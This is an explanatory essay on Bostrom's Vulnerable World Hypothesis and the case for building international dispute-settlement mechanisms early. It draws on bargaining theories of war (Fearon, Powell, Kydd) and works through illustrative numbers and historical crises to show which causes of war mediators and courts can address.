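# Building ways to settle disputes between states in peacetime, before more destructive weapons arrive

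## What is the advice, and why build before the danger appears?

A dispute-settlement mechanism is a standing procedure or body through which states can resolve disagreements without force. Some mechanisms only establish facts or help the parties talk. Others, such as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, issue rulings that bind the states in the case. Governments have built them for many reasons, including trade, disputed borders and the wish to prevent another world war.

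In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom added a reason that concerns weapons nobody has invented yet. He writes that we should build "stronger mechanisms for resolving international disputes" while the world is fairly peaceful, like a squirrel storing nuts for the winter. The danger he has in mind is a military technology that makes war more destructive and also gives a larger advantage to the side that strikes first. States would then have more reason to start a war, even though they would have more to lose from it. Bostrom does not explain how dispute settlement would help, but presumably a state that trusts another way to settle its disputes has less reason to consider striking first.

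### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

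Under the hypothesis, a black ball devastates civilization only if the world stays in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features. First, states cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every small group determined to commit a serious crime. Second, no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, the world contains many actors with different motives, most of them self-interested and a few willing to destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. Better dispute settlement would change only part of the second feature, the weakness of global governance.

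Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He estimates that the two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed less than half that share of humanity, and that the Great Depression cut world output by 15 per cent at most. He deliberately set this threshold below extinction, so a nuclear war that left most of humanity alive could count. His reason is that people who dislike powerful government might still accept it to avoid destruction on this scale.

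Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types. The advice about disputes belongs to Type-2a, or "safe first strike", in which a technology gives powerful actors, usually states, the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to do it. His example is an altered Cold War. Many nuclear strategists hold that relations between the superpowers became more stable by the mid-1960s, once each could absorb an attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines helped most, because an attacker could not expect to find them all. In Bostrom's scenario, submarines are easy to track, one nuclear blast disables other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody can detect a launch in time to respond. Whichever side fired first would destroy the other and survive relatively unharmed, so fear alone might start a war. In a variant, the attacker also has something to gain, for instance because new technology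 has made land or raw materials worth conquering again. He suggests that biological weapons, swarms of killer drones, atomically precise manufacturing or artificial intelligence might one day create such incentives.

Dispute settlement has little to offer against the other three types:

- In Type-1, "easy nukes", individuals or small groups gain the power of mass destruction. A man with a private bomb and a wish to use it is not a party to any international dispute.
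- In Type-2b, "worse global warming", a great many actors each do slight damage that adds up to devastation. A court could hear a quarrel between states over who must cut emissions, but most of the work lies in changing what millions of people and firms do.
- In Type-0, "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden risk that everyone misjudges. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter. Here there is no quarrel to settle.

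Bostrom's Type-2a also includes cases where rivals keep developing a risky technology because each fears the other will get it first. He suggests that the leaders of the Manhattan Project might have accepted a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere rather than leave Nazi Germany with the only bomb. He thinks a race to build superintelligent machines could produce the same pressure. These cases are borderline because no one attacks and the disaster is an accident. A mediator or a court could help only if the rivals were willing to bring the race, or the quarrel behind it, to a third party.

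### A modest sentence and a much larger demand

The line about the squirrel appears in a short list of policy implications at the head of Bostrom's paper. The main text doesn't discuss mediators, arbitration or international courts. Bostrom's answer to the safe first strike is "effective global governance", which would make the solution "trivial": prohibit all states from using the technology destructively. For nuclear weapons, that could mean dismantling every warhead under inspections as intrusive as necessary, or leaving an arsenal in the hands of the global institution itself. Bostrom says the nuclear danger has lasted so long because there has been no governance strong enough to enforce a treaty and "compel disputants to accept a compromise". He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one dominant superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution in an emergency.

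Bostrom does not say how far he wants states to go from a mechanism for resolving disputes towards a power to compel disputants. In his conclusions he says that it might be prudent to begin with partial solutions, though his own examples come mostly from biosecurity. He also warns that stronger domestic surveillance could make a safe first strike more likely if states still lack reliable ways to resolve their disputes. The most sensible reading, then, is that dispute settlement is a partial measure worth having before, or without, anything more ambitious. The difference between settling disputes and compelling states matters for the evidence, because the record of courts and mediators that work by consent cannot show that a body with power to overrule states would succeed. Nor would a panel of arbitrators necessarily pose the dangers of concentrated world power.

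Dispute settlement is also different from arms control and world government. Arms control limits the weapons that states may hold or use. Dispute settlement leaves those weapons in place and addresses the quarrels that might lead states to use them, such as where a maritime boundary lies. A world government would make law for every state and enforce it with or without that state's agreement, but a court can work without a world legislature. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Strengthening the International Rule of Law*, note that in 1944 the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen thought a compulsory international court less controversial than an international legislature or executive, and more important for preventing war. They also argue that disarmament becomes very difficult without peaceful settlement. This is plausible, since a state that gives up weapons wants some other way to defend its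 claims.

### What states already have

The UN Charter of 1945 obliges members to settle their disputes peacefully but lets them choose the method. Article 33 lists negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional agencies or arrangements, and any other peaceful means.

In negotiation, the parties deal with each other directly. An enquiry brings in outsiders to establish what happened. A mediator helps the parties towards terms, which they remain free to refuse. Conciliation is more formal than mediation, with a third party examining the dispute and recommending a non-binding settlement. Arbitration ends in a binding decision by judges whom the parties choose for the case. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), which administers such cases but has no permanent bench, has 127 contracting parties. Judicial settlement, or adjudication, is a binding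 decision by a standing court such as the ICJ.

All of these ways to settle disputes depend on consent, and the rule is strict for courts. An international court cannot hear a case between states unless all of them have agreed to its jurisdiction (Vermeer and Akande 2019, *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*). They can agree after a dispute has begun, by a special agreement that refers it to the court, or years ahead. Many treaties include a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to a court, and a few, such as the 1948 Pact of Bogotá among American states, cover disputes in general.

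The ICJ's optional clause is another way of consenting in advance. A state may declare that it accepts the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made the same declaration. It can then sue those states without asking their permission, and they can sue it. Under this compulsory jurisdiction, a state cannot escape a case merely because it dislikes it. The clause was a compromise between small and middle powers, which mostly wanted the court to have compulsory jurisdiction over all states, and the leading great powers, which did not.

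Most cases reach the ICJ because states consented in advance. Vermeer and Akande count 150 contentious cases up to December 2019, and in 111 of them one state brought the case alone, relying on consent already given. This is perhaps the most useful fact about the present system for Bostrom's advice, because a government may be unwilling to go before a judge during a crisis but can still be taken there if it consented in calmer times.

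Coverage is patchy, though. All 193 UN members are parties to the court's Statute, but that alone does not expose a state to a lawsuit. The United Nations counts more than 300 treaties that give the court jurisdiction over particular kinds of dispute. Only 75 states, or 39 per cent of the membership, have accepted the optional clause, including Iceland in February 2026, according to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*. Many of the 75 exclude whole categories of dispute. The Government of Canada (2023) reserves the right to add further exclusions at any time, with immediate effect. Germany narrowed its declaration in October 2025 in response to a case Nicaragua had brought against it over Gaza, according to Marquardt (2026), in *Necessitated Negotiations*.

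The gap in acceptance is widest among the most powerful states. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts the clause. Its legal adviser, Langrish, reaffirmed that commitment at the General Assembly in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*. The United States, Russia, China and France have no declaration in force, and they are also among the states most likely to own a weapon of the kind Bostrom fears.

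The Security Council, whose main task is to keep the peace, also helps settle disputes. It may investigate a quarrel that could endanger peace, call on the parties to use the methods listed in Article 33, and recommend either a procedure or actual terms. Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that, on the prevailing reading, none of this binds the parties. The Council can order sanctions or force under a different chapter of the Charter, but any permanent member can veto a proposal on a matter of substance by voting against it. The Charter (United Nations, 2015) requires a state to abstain when the Council votes on recommendations about a dispute to which that state is a party, but not when it votes on coercive measures. If a state wins at the ICJ and the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can ask the Council to act, but a permanent member may veto that too.

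### What "stronger" could mean

Bostrom leaves the word "stronger" undefined. Four measures make it usable.

- *Access without fresh consent.* Can a state start the procedure when its opponent, at that moment, would rather not?
- *Binding outcomes.* Do the parties have a legal duty to follow the result?
- *Fact-finding capacity.* Can the body discover for itself what happened, with investigators, experts and a right to documents and witnesses, or does it depend on what the parties choose to show?
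- *Enforcement.* What happens to a state that ignores the result?

The ICJ can issue binding rulings but is weak at enforcing them. Access depends on which states are in dispute and what the dispute is about, and the court relies heavily on the parties for evidence. The Security Council's peaceful-settlement powers have almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Any UN member can bring a dispute to the Council, and the Council can investigate it, but it can only recommend an outcome.

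Lopez-Claros and colleagues would raise all four at once. Their revised Charter would put every member under the ICJ's jurisdiction and require parties to work through settlement procedures in a set order and within set times. The court would gain powers to collect evidence and compel testimony, and a new Executive Council without a veto would enforce its judgments. They also revive a proposal by the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn for a world conciliation tribunal, which would investigate disputes and bring the parties to agreement. Its recommendations would bind only those who consented. The tribunal would add considerable fact-finding capacity without adding compulsion, which shows that the measures can be raised separately.

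Strengthening a mechanism on one of the four measures can also weaken it on another. Every UN member accepts the ICJ's Statute, which commits them to little, but fewer than two in five accept the optional clause, which can allow other states to take them to court. A mechanism that looks stronger on paper may attract fewer members, and the missing states may be those that matter most. The four measures also don't capture results, since a mediator who scores near zero on binding outcomes and enforcement may still stop a war.

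### The argument for building early

Bostrom asks why states shouldn't wait to adopt his proposals for global governance until they can see the dangerous invention coming. His answer also applies to dispute settlement.

He begins by arguing that governments are slow to agree. Somebody has to explain why an arrangement is needed and answer the objections. States then have to negotiate terms they can all accept, work out the details and set up the institution. A few holdouts or domestic opponents can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

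There may be little warning. Bostrom says protection might even have to be in place before everyone sees the danger. That would happen if people could still deny the danger, or if those who understood it could not explain it without teaching others how to build the weapon.

Fear does not reliably produce agreement either. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility. Their arsenals still grew to a peak of 70,000 warheads in 1986, and several decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom grants that a greater risk from a worse weapon might make states more willing to cooperate. But a weapon that rewards the first strike would also give each state a stronger reason to stay out of an agreement or cheat on it. He concludes that it would be unwise to count on states to improvise cooperation once the danger is visible.

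History gives the first two steps some support. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb in August 1945, just under twelve years later. Most governments had far less warning because the work was secret. International institutions can take much longer to build. States anticipated an international criminal court in the Genocide Convention of 1948 but did not adopt its statute until 1998, as Lopez-Claros and colleagues recount, and the court opened about four years later. It tries individuals and does not settle disputes between states, so the comparison applies only to how long such institutions take to create. Some have been created faster. The Security Council set up a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, while the fighting there was still going on, which it could do because no permanent member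 objected.

The step about fear is weaker. Bostrom's evidence concerns disarmament, and rivals who refuse to give up their weapons might still agree on a way to handle a border incident. He himself notes that states solved one global problem, the thinning of the ozone layer, through the Montreal Protocol.

"Early" also has two meanings. It can mean before the weapon is visible or while relations between states are calm. Bostrom's timing argument supports the first. The squirrel implies the second as well, but he offers very little support for it. The closest he comes is a remark that a well-meant surveillance project begun in comparative calm might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. The same could be true of courts, but governments on good terms won't necessarily take the trouble to build them.

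### An illustration with numbers

The figures below are illustrative guesses, not taken from any source. Suppose that a useful mechanism takes ten years to build. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance that some state can use the weapon as soon as the danger is obvious to everyone, a 40 per cent chance that this takes another five years, and a 30 per cent chance that it takes another fifteen.

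| Warning time | Assumed chance | Building starts at the warning | Building starts 5 years before it | Building starts 10 years before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Too late | Too late | Ready |
| 5 years | 40% | Too late | Ready | Ready |
| 15 years | 30% | Ready | Ready | Ready |
| **Chance of being ready** | | **30%** | **70%** | **100%** |

Starting five years early gives more than half the benefit of starting ten years early. Here, the first five years add 40 percentage points to the share of cases in which states are ready in time, and the next five add 30. An early start helps only because the mechanism can take longer to build than the warning allows. If it took two years to build, states that waited for the warning would be ready in 70 per cent of cases. If every weapon gave ten years' notice, an early start would add nothing.

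Building a mechanism early helps only if it still works when it is needed. If 40 per cent of mechanisms built early have decayed by then, early builders are ready in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for those who wait. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that such a weapon ever arrives, and a 2 per cent chance that a working mechanism averts the war that would otherwise follow. Building early then raises the chance of averting the catastrophe by 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.0003, or three in ten thousand. At Bostrom's threshold of roughly 1.2 billion deaths, that saves an expected 360,000 lives.

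There is reason to be a little suspicious of a result like this. If building early carried its own three-in-ten-thousand chance of *causing* a disaster of the same size, the whole benefit would disappear, and nobody can measure either chance that precisely. The economist Robin Hanson made the general point in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his 2018 reply to Bostrom on the blog Overcoming Bias. Citing the lawyers' maxim "bad cases make bad law", he wrote that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely extreme scenarios that favour more governance against those that favour less.

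### The case for waiting

One argument for waiting is that nobody knows what the weapon will be, which states will have it or what they will be quarrelling about, so an institution built now may suit the wrong danger. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make civilization's end near-inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is. If that is right, the black ball is no reason to hurry. Hanson adds that existing governance handles extreme scenarios especially badly. He also doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, but that doubt applies to "easy nukes" and not to the safe first strike.

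States might also wait in the hope of better tools. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said of work on the risks of advanced AI that "probably now isn't the right time", although at some point it would deserve a fair bit of effort. The same thought applies easily to courts, since later builders will know more about the threat and may have better means of checking facts. In the illustration above, states that wait are ready half as often as early builders, so waiting is better only if the later mechanism works more than twice as well as the early one. It would have to work about 3.3 times as well if early builders whose mechanism has decayed can start again at the warning and get the improved version too.

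Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a large fire and would think one absurd. Once they learn enough chemistry to make oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could start a blaze that spreads across the sands. Until then they have no warning, because the knowledge that reveals the danger also creates it. They cannot prepare for this particular threat in advance, and if they wait until they can identify it, they will be too late.

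States can prepare in general, and here dispute settlement has an advantage over most other precautions. A treaty that lets either party take a border dispute to a court doesn't have to describe a weapon, as a ban would, and it can be useful in ordinary disputes even if no black ball ever turns up. Hanson ends close to this position, since he would make it a priority to improve governance capacities in general. The case for waiting is strongest for fact-finding, which depends on the technology. Inspectors who know how to count missiles would be of little use in a dispute about a pathogen, so that part can reasonably wait until the threat is clearer. The case for waiting is weaker for advance consent to jurisdiction, which takes longer to obtain and depends much less on what the weapon turns out to be.

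## Which causes of war can a mediator or court remove?

Setting up mediation and courts early is worthwhile only if they can remove some of the reasons states fight. These reasons are harder to identify than they look, because war kills people and destroys property. Two governments in a quarrel could avoid much of this loss by agreeing beforehand on roughly the terms that fighting would bring. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a theory around this puzzle. He argued that most explanations of war show why a government might gain from fighting, but not why it could not have gained more by bargaining.

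Some leaders misjudge the losses a war will bring, and others leave soldiers and citizens to bear them. Fearon at first sets aside both kinds of leader and asks how war could happen between governments that weigh the losses carefully.

### Why a deal should exist

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory, and the winner of a war takes all of it. A would win with probability *p*. War would cost A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, in the same units as the prize. On average, A can expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. A therefore prefers peace if its share is larger than *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is smaller than *p* + *b*. Both sides prefer any division between those limits to war. These divisions form the bargaining range, and its width is *a* + *b*, the combined cost of the war.

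Fearon uses an example with money to show how both sides can do better by settling than by fighting. Two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off. If one player is stronger, the range of such splits shifts in that player's favor but does not disappear. If A had a 0.8 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war cost each side 0.1, both sides would be better off with any agreement that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9.

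The costs of war are measured relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other face high costs even if a war between them would do modest damage. If new technology made conquest profitable again, as in Bostrom's variant of the safe first strike, the same casualties would count as a smaller cost and the range would shrink.

Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions, which he thinks are mild. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two governments estimate it differently. The second is that leaders like half the prize at least as much as an even chance of getting all of it or none, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception. The third is that the parties can divide the prize.

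### Secrets and bluffing

Two governments can fail to find a deal that would suit both. Each knows more about its own forces and willingness to fight than its rival does, and has reasons to mislead.

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) gives a small example in which two countries dispute a prize worth 1. Country 1 makes one demand, and country 2 either accepts it or fights. Country 1 has a 0.4 chance of winning a war and a war cost of 0.1, so its expected payoff from fighting is 0.3. Country 2's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and only country 2 knows which. If country 1 demands 0.5, country 2 accepts in either case. If country 1 demands 0.9, country 2 accepts when its cost is high and fights when its cost is low, so country 1 gets an average of 0.6. Country 1 therefore makes the larger demand, despite a 50% chance of war, because 0.6 is more than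 the 0.5 it could get for certain.

Country 2 cannot solve this by announcing its costs. If its cost of war is high, it would keep 0.5 instead of 0.1 by convincing country 1 that the cost is low, so country 1 has no reason to believe the announcement. A signal is convincing only if a country that was bluffing would hesitate to send it. Mobilizing troops or making a public promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking may be convincing, but both also make it harder to back down.

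Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin discounted such warnings because its foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany's chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly he had backed Austria, and British proposals for a mediation conference gave him another chance to mislead, because he could pretend to go along with them. Partly as a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a blunter warning until 29 July.

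States also keep secrets to protect a surprise attack. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Russia might have compromised had it known what Japan knew. But the Russians would have dismissed a bare claim that Japan could win, and explaining the plan would have ruined it. So a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first may also lead states to hide the facts a mediator would need.

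Better information does not always make peace more likely. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain grew more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions for land in the east: "I don't see any way of accommodating him". A mediator who had accurately described those ambitions a year earlier might have caused the war to start sooner. Powell also cites civil wars that go on for years after the fighters have learned each other's strength and resolve, which suggests that something besides secrecy keeps them fighting.

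### Stakes that cannot be divided

If two states want the same holy site or throne, they may be unable to divide it. Fearon accepts that this could cause war in principle but doubts that it often does. One state can pay the other, or they can link the dispute to another one. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain. States could also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain, and two candidates could in theory have taken turns. The obstacle was political, because the public at home would never have accepted this.

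Powell goes further and argues that a deal exists even when the prize is indivisible. Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and that fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, the draw would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both would gain because nothing is destroyed. But after the draw, the loser has nothing and can still fight. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, in which one side would have reason to break the agreement later. He compares the draw to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of litigation but is of little use unless it binds them.

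The comparison helps explain which states will go to court. A court case over an indivisible island is also a gamble, but the odds depend on law rather than armies. In the example, A would accept a court if its chance of winning there were at least 0.48, and B would accept if its own were at least 0.32. Both would therefore accept any court that gave A a chance between 0.48 and 0.68. A state with a powerful army and a weak legal case would do better to stay away. If B loses in court, complying leaves it with nothing, while fighting is still worth 0.32. B therefore has reason to comply only if defying the ruling brings penalties worth at least 0.32, on top of the losses from war itself. These could include sanctions, lost allies or a damaged reputation.

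### When striking first pays

A commitment problem is harder to solve when a state can strike first without facing retaliation. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than face him in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Expecting to meet again does not help, because whoever is shot first will be dead and unable to retaliate.

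To put this in numbers, let *f* be A's chance of winning if A strikes first and *s* its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least *f* − *a*. B, which wins with probability 1 − *s* when it attacks, must get at least 1 − *s* − *b*, which leaves A at most *s* + *b*. A share that restrains both sides exists only if *f* − *a* is no larger than *s* + *b*. Rearranged, the condition is

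*f* − *s* ≤ *a* + *b*

Peace is possible only if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

| Situation | A's chance if it strikes first / is struck first | Cost to an attacker | Least each side must have | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest advantage | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Large advantage | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | None |
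| Large advantage, costlier war | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Large advantage, attacker spared | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | None |

With a modest first-strike advantage, there is still a range of settlements both sides would accept, but it is only a third as wide as it would be if both sides always had even odds. With the large advantage and costs of 0.30 each, each side needs 0.60 to stay peaceful, so no settlement can satisfy both, because they need a total of 1.20 from a prize worth 1. Raising the cost to 0.50 each makes a settlement possible again. Greater destructiveness therefore widens the range, while a greater first-strike advantage narrows it. Bostrom fears a weapon that increases both, which could make war more or less likely, depending on which increases more.

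The last row shows a case in which a more destructive weapon does not help keep the peace. The condition counts only the costs each state would bear as the attacker. A weapon might inflict damage of 1.0 on its victim and only 0.10 on the side that uses it. The total of 1.10 is well above the 0.80 gain from striking first, but no division keeps the peace, because harm to the enemy does not deter an attacker. This case is much closer to Bostrom's safe first strike. Fearon shows that if striking first saved the attacker money and lives without improving its odds of winning, the range of divisions that keep the peace would narrow but not disappear. With even odds and an attacker's cost of 0.02, for instance, it would run from 0.48 to 0.52.

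Harm to the victim also matters because it can make a state attack out of fear. In the example with the modest advantage, if A holds half the prize, peace is worth 0.50 to A and striking first is worth 0.45, so A has no wish to attack. But if B strikes first, A can expect only 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. If A could be sure of striking first, it would do better to attack once it thought B was more than 20 per cent likely to do so. If the victim's cost were 1.0 instead of 0.15, that threshold would fall to about 5 per cent. Fearon doubts that two states would go to war this way when both prefer peace and only need to reassure each other, but talking could at least solve the problem if it arose.

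He also doubts that a first-strike advantage has often closed the range. European leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of attacking, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. Concern about striking first arose late in the crisis, and leaders weighed it against the political damage of appearing to be the aggressor. He thinks such advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by narrowing the range, so that a smaller misjudgement is enough to cause war. This argument is less reassuring about a new weapon than about familiar ones, because rivals would have no record of living peacefully with it.

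### When power is shifting

A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. Fearon argues that such a state usually fears the peace terms it would have to accept then, and only sometimes a future attack. The rising state could promise to keep its demands moderate, but once it is strong it will have a strong incentive to ask for more.

In a two-period example, the prize yields 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and the winner of a war keeps all the yield still to come. Each side loses 0.15 in a war, whether it happens today or tomorrow. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.2 tomorrow.

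The declining state can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.15 = 1.45 if it fights today. If it waits, its rival can offer at most 1 today, which is everything. Tomorrow the rival could get 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 by fighting and will not settle for less, so the declining state would get at most 0.35. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.35, so the declining state attacks even though neither side has misjudged anything.

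Powell gives the general condition. Let *T* be the total value still to come, *D* what the declining state can secure by fighting now, *R* what the rising state can secure by fighting now, and *R′* what it can secure by fighting next period. Leaving aside any discount for the future, war follows if

*R′* − *R* > *T* − (*R* + *D*)

The left side is the growth in the rising state's power, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. In this example, the rising state's war payoff grows from 0.25 to 0.65, a gain of 0.40, while peace would save only 0.30.

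The declining state attacks because power shifts so quickly. If its chance of winning fell only to 0.5, waiting could be worth as much as 1.65, more than the 1.45 it gets from fighting today. A higher cost of war can also prevent the attack. If war cost each side 0.30, fighting today would be worth 1.30 and waiting could be worth up to 1.50. But the 1.50 assumes that the rising state leaves its weakened rival a generous share tomorrow. If the rising state drives the hardest bargain it can, the declining state gets nothing tomorrow, so it attacks today.

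German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power. Fearon thinks this worry made them more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. The same problem could arise if one state expected a rival to pull far ahead in AI.

Powell treats the first-strike advantage as another shift in power, since a state that bargains for one more day gives its rival the chance to strike. A concession can also shift power if the thing conceded is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Gradual transfers are safer than sudden ones. In Powell's version of the model, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, handing over land makes war certain only if it raises the recipient's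 chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points.

Preventive war can also arise without a shift in power, if deterrence is too expensive to sustain. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the United States might deter the Soviet Union but be unable to bear the cost of doing so indefinitely. In that case, he wrote, it would have to consider whether to start a war at the best moment. A court could settle every border dispute between two such rivals without making deterrence any cheaper, but arms control might lower its cost.

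### Matching the help to the cause

A third party can do several quite different things, and the wrong one may be useless or worse.

| What stands in the way | Help that fits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| One side misjudges the other's strength or resolve | Facts that the third party has found for itself | The truth may show that no acceptable deal exists |
| Several deals would do, but the parties cannot agree on one | A focal settlement, meaning a proposal that both can expect the other to accept | Neither side will accept terms it likes less than war |
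| Nobody can divide the stake | A binding ruling | The loser must comply |
| Each side fears an attack that neither wants to make | Reassurance, a pause, monitoring | The warning must arrive in time to matter |
| Attack pays even if the other side would keep the peace | Enforcement, or forces that are harder to destroy | Someone must be able to hurt the attacker |
| Power is shifting quickly | A guarantee of tomorrow's terms, or a slower shift | Delay alone makes the danger worse |

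Suggesting a focal settlement is probably the easiest way for a mediator or court to help. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, notes that plain talk works well between people who mainly want to coordinate. Two friends arranging where to meet, for example, have no reason to lie. If any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 would keep the peace, A wants 0.55 and B wants 0.45, but both governments can settle on 0.50 if a respected outsider proposes it. A court judgment can also give them a point to settle on, even if nobody enforces it.

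Buying time is riskier. A pause helps when tempers are high or when each side needs to check whether an alarm is false. But a declining state's position worsens with every month of delay, and two states with vulnerable forces both remain open to attack while they talk. A compulsory cooling-off period would suit a border clash much better than a crisis over a weapon that one side is about to acquire.

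Monitoring can reduce the advantage of striking first. Suppose inspectors would notice preparations for an attack early enough for the victim to disperse its forces. If this cut the attacker's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7, then with costs of 0.30 for each side, the bargaining range would reopen, from 0.40 to 0.60. This works only if the victim can use the warning. In Bostrom's scenario, nobody can detect a launch in time to respond, so inspectors would have to detect preparations well before the launch.

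The same figures indicate how strong enforcement would have to be. In the second row of the first-strike table, each state needs 0.60 but would have 0.50 under an equal split. A penalty of 0.10 for attacking, on top of the ordinary costs of war, would hold both back. Where the weapon spares the attacker, the penalty would have to be 0.30. In the case of the shift in power, a guarantor would have to secure the declining state 0.45 tomorrow, when its rival could otherwise push it down to 0.05. Although these numbers are modest, enforcement would mean punishing a state that had just destroyed its main rival and might still have the weapon. An order from the ICJ would add to the penalty only the damage that defiance does to a state's standing and alliances.

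### When states believe a mediator

Researchers have studied the supply of information more closely than the other tasks, and have found that the mediator's own motives affect whether leaders believe it. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. This was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin helped persuade Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, that NATO was preparing a ground invasion, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms.

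Kydd attributes the difference to which side the mediator favoured. Haig sympathized with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain was bluffing. Russia leaned towards Serbia, so it had no reason to frighten Milošević into a needless concession. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the invasion threat mattered little. Kydd also finds that neutral mediators lack credibility. If a mediator cares only about avoiding war, its safest course is always to tell each side that the other will fight, since frightened states make larger concessions. Both sides understand this and discount the warning. To be credible, a mediator must favour the listener enough to tell it when the opponent looks ready to give way. A mediator more extreme than the listener would also fail, because it would advise standing firm whatever it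 had learned.

This result assumes a mediator with no stake in honesty, so it is less discouraging for a neutral international body than it looks. Kydd (2006) later found that a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty can make up for indifference to the issue, or for a limited amount of bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democratic mediators risk more by lying, because a free press is more likely to expose them. A standing body that expects to handle many disputes has more to lose from one lie than an envoy on a single mission. Because a reputation takes time to earn, this is a good argument for building the body before a crisis.

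Kydd assumes that the mediator knows something the parties do not, and Fey and Ramsay ask where that knowledge comes from. If the mediator only carries messages, a state that would gain by lying to its enemy gains just as much by lying to a mediator the enemy believes. If the enemy does not believe the mediator, the state can safely tell the truth, but doing so has no effect. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the secret is a state's own cost of fighting or its resolve, such a mediator can achieve nothing that direct talks could not, whatever the mediator's bias and however the talks are arranged. A mediator with independent knowledge does not face this barrier. When the American envoy Robert Gates visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis, he brought US intelligence and war-game results indicating that neither side would gain from a war.

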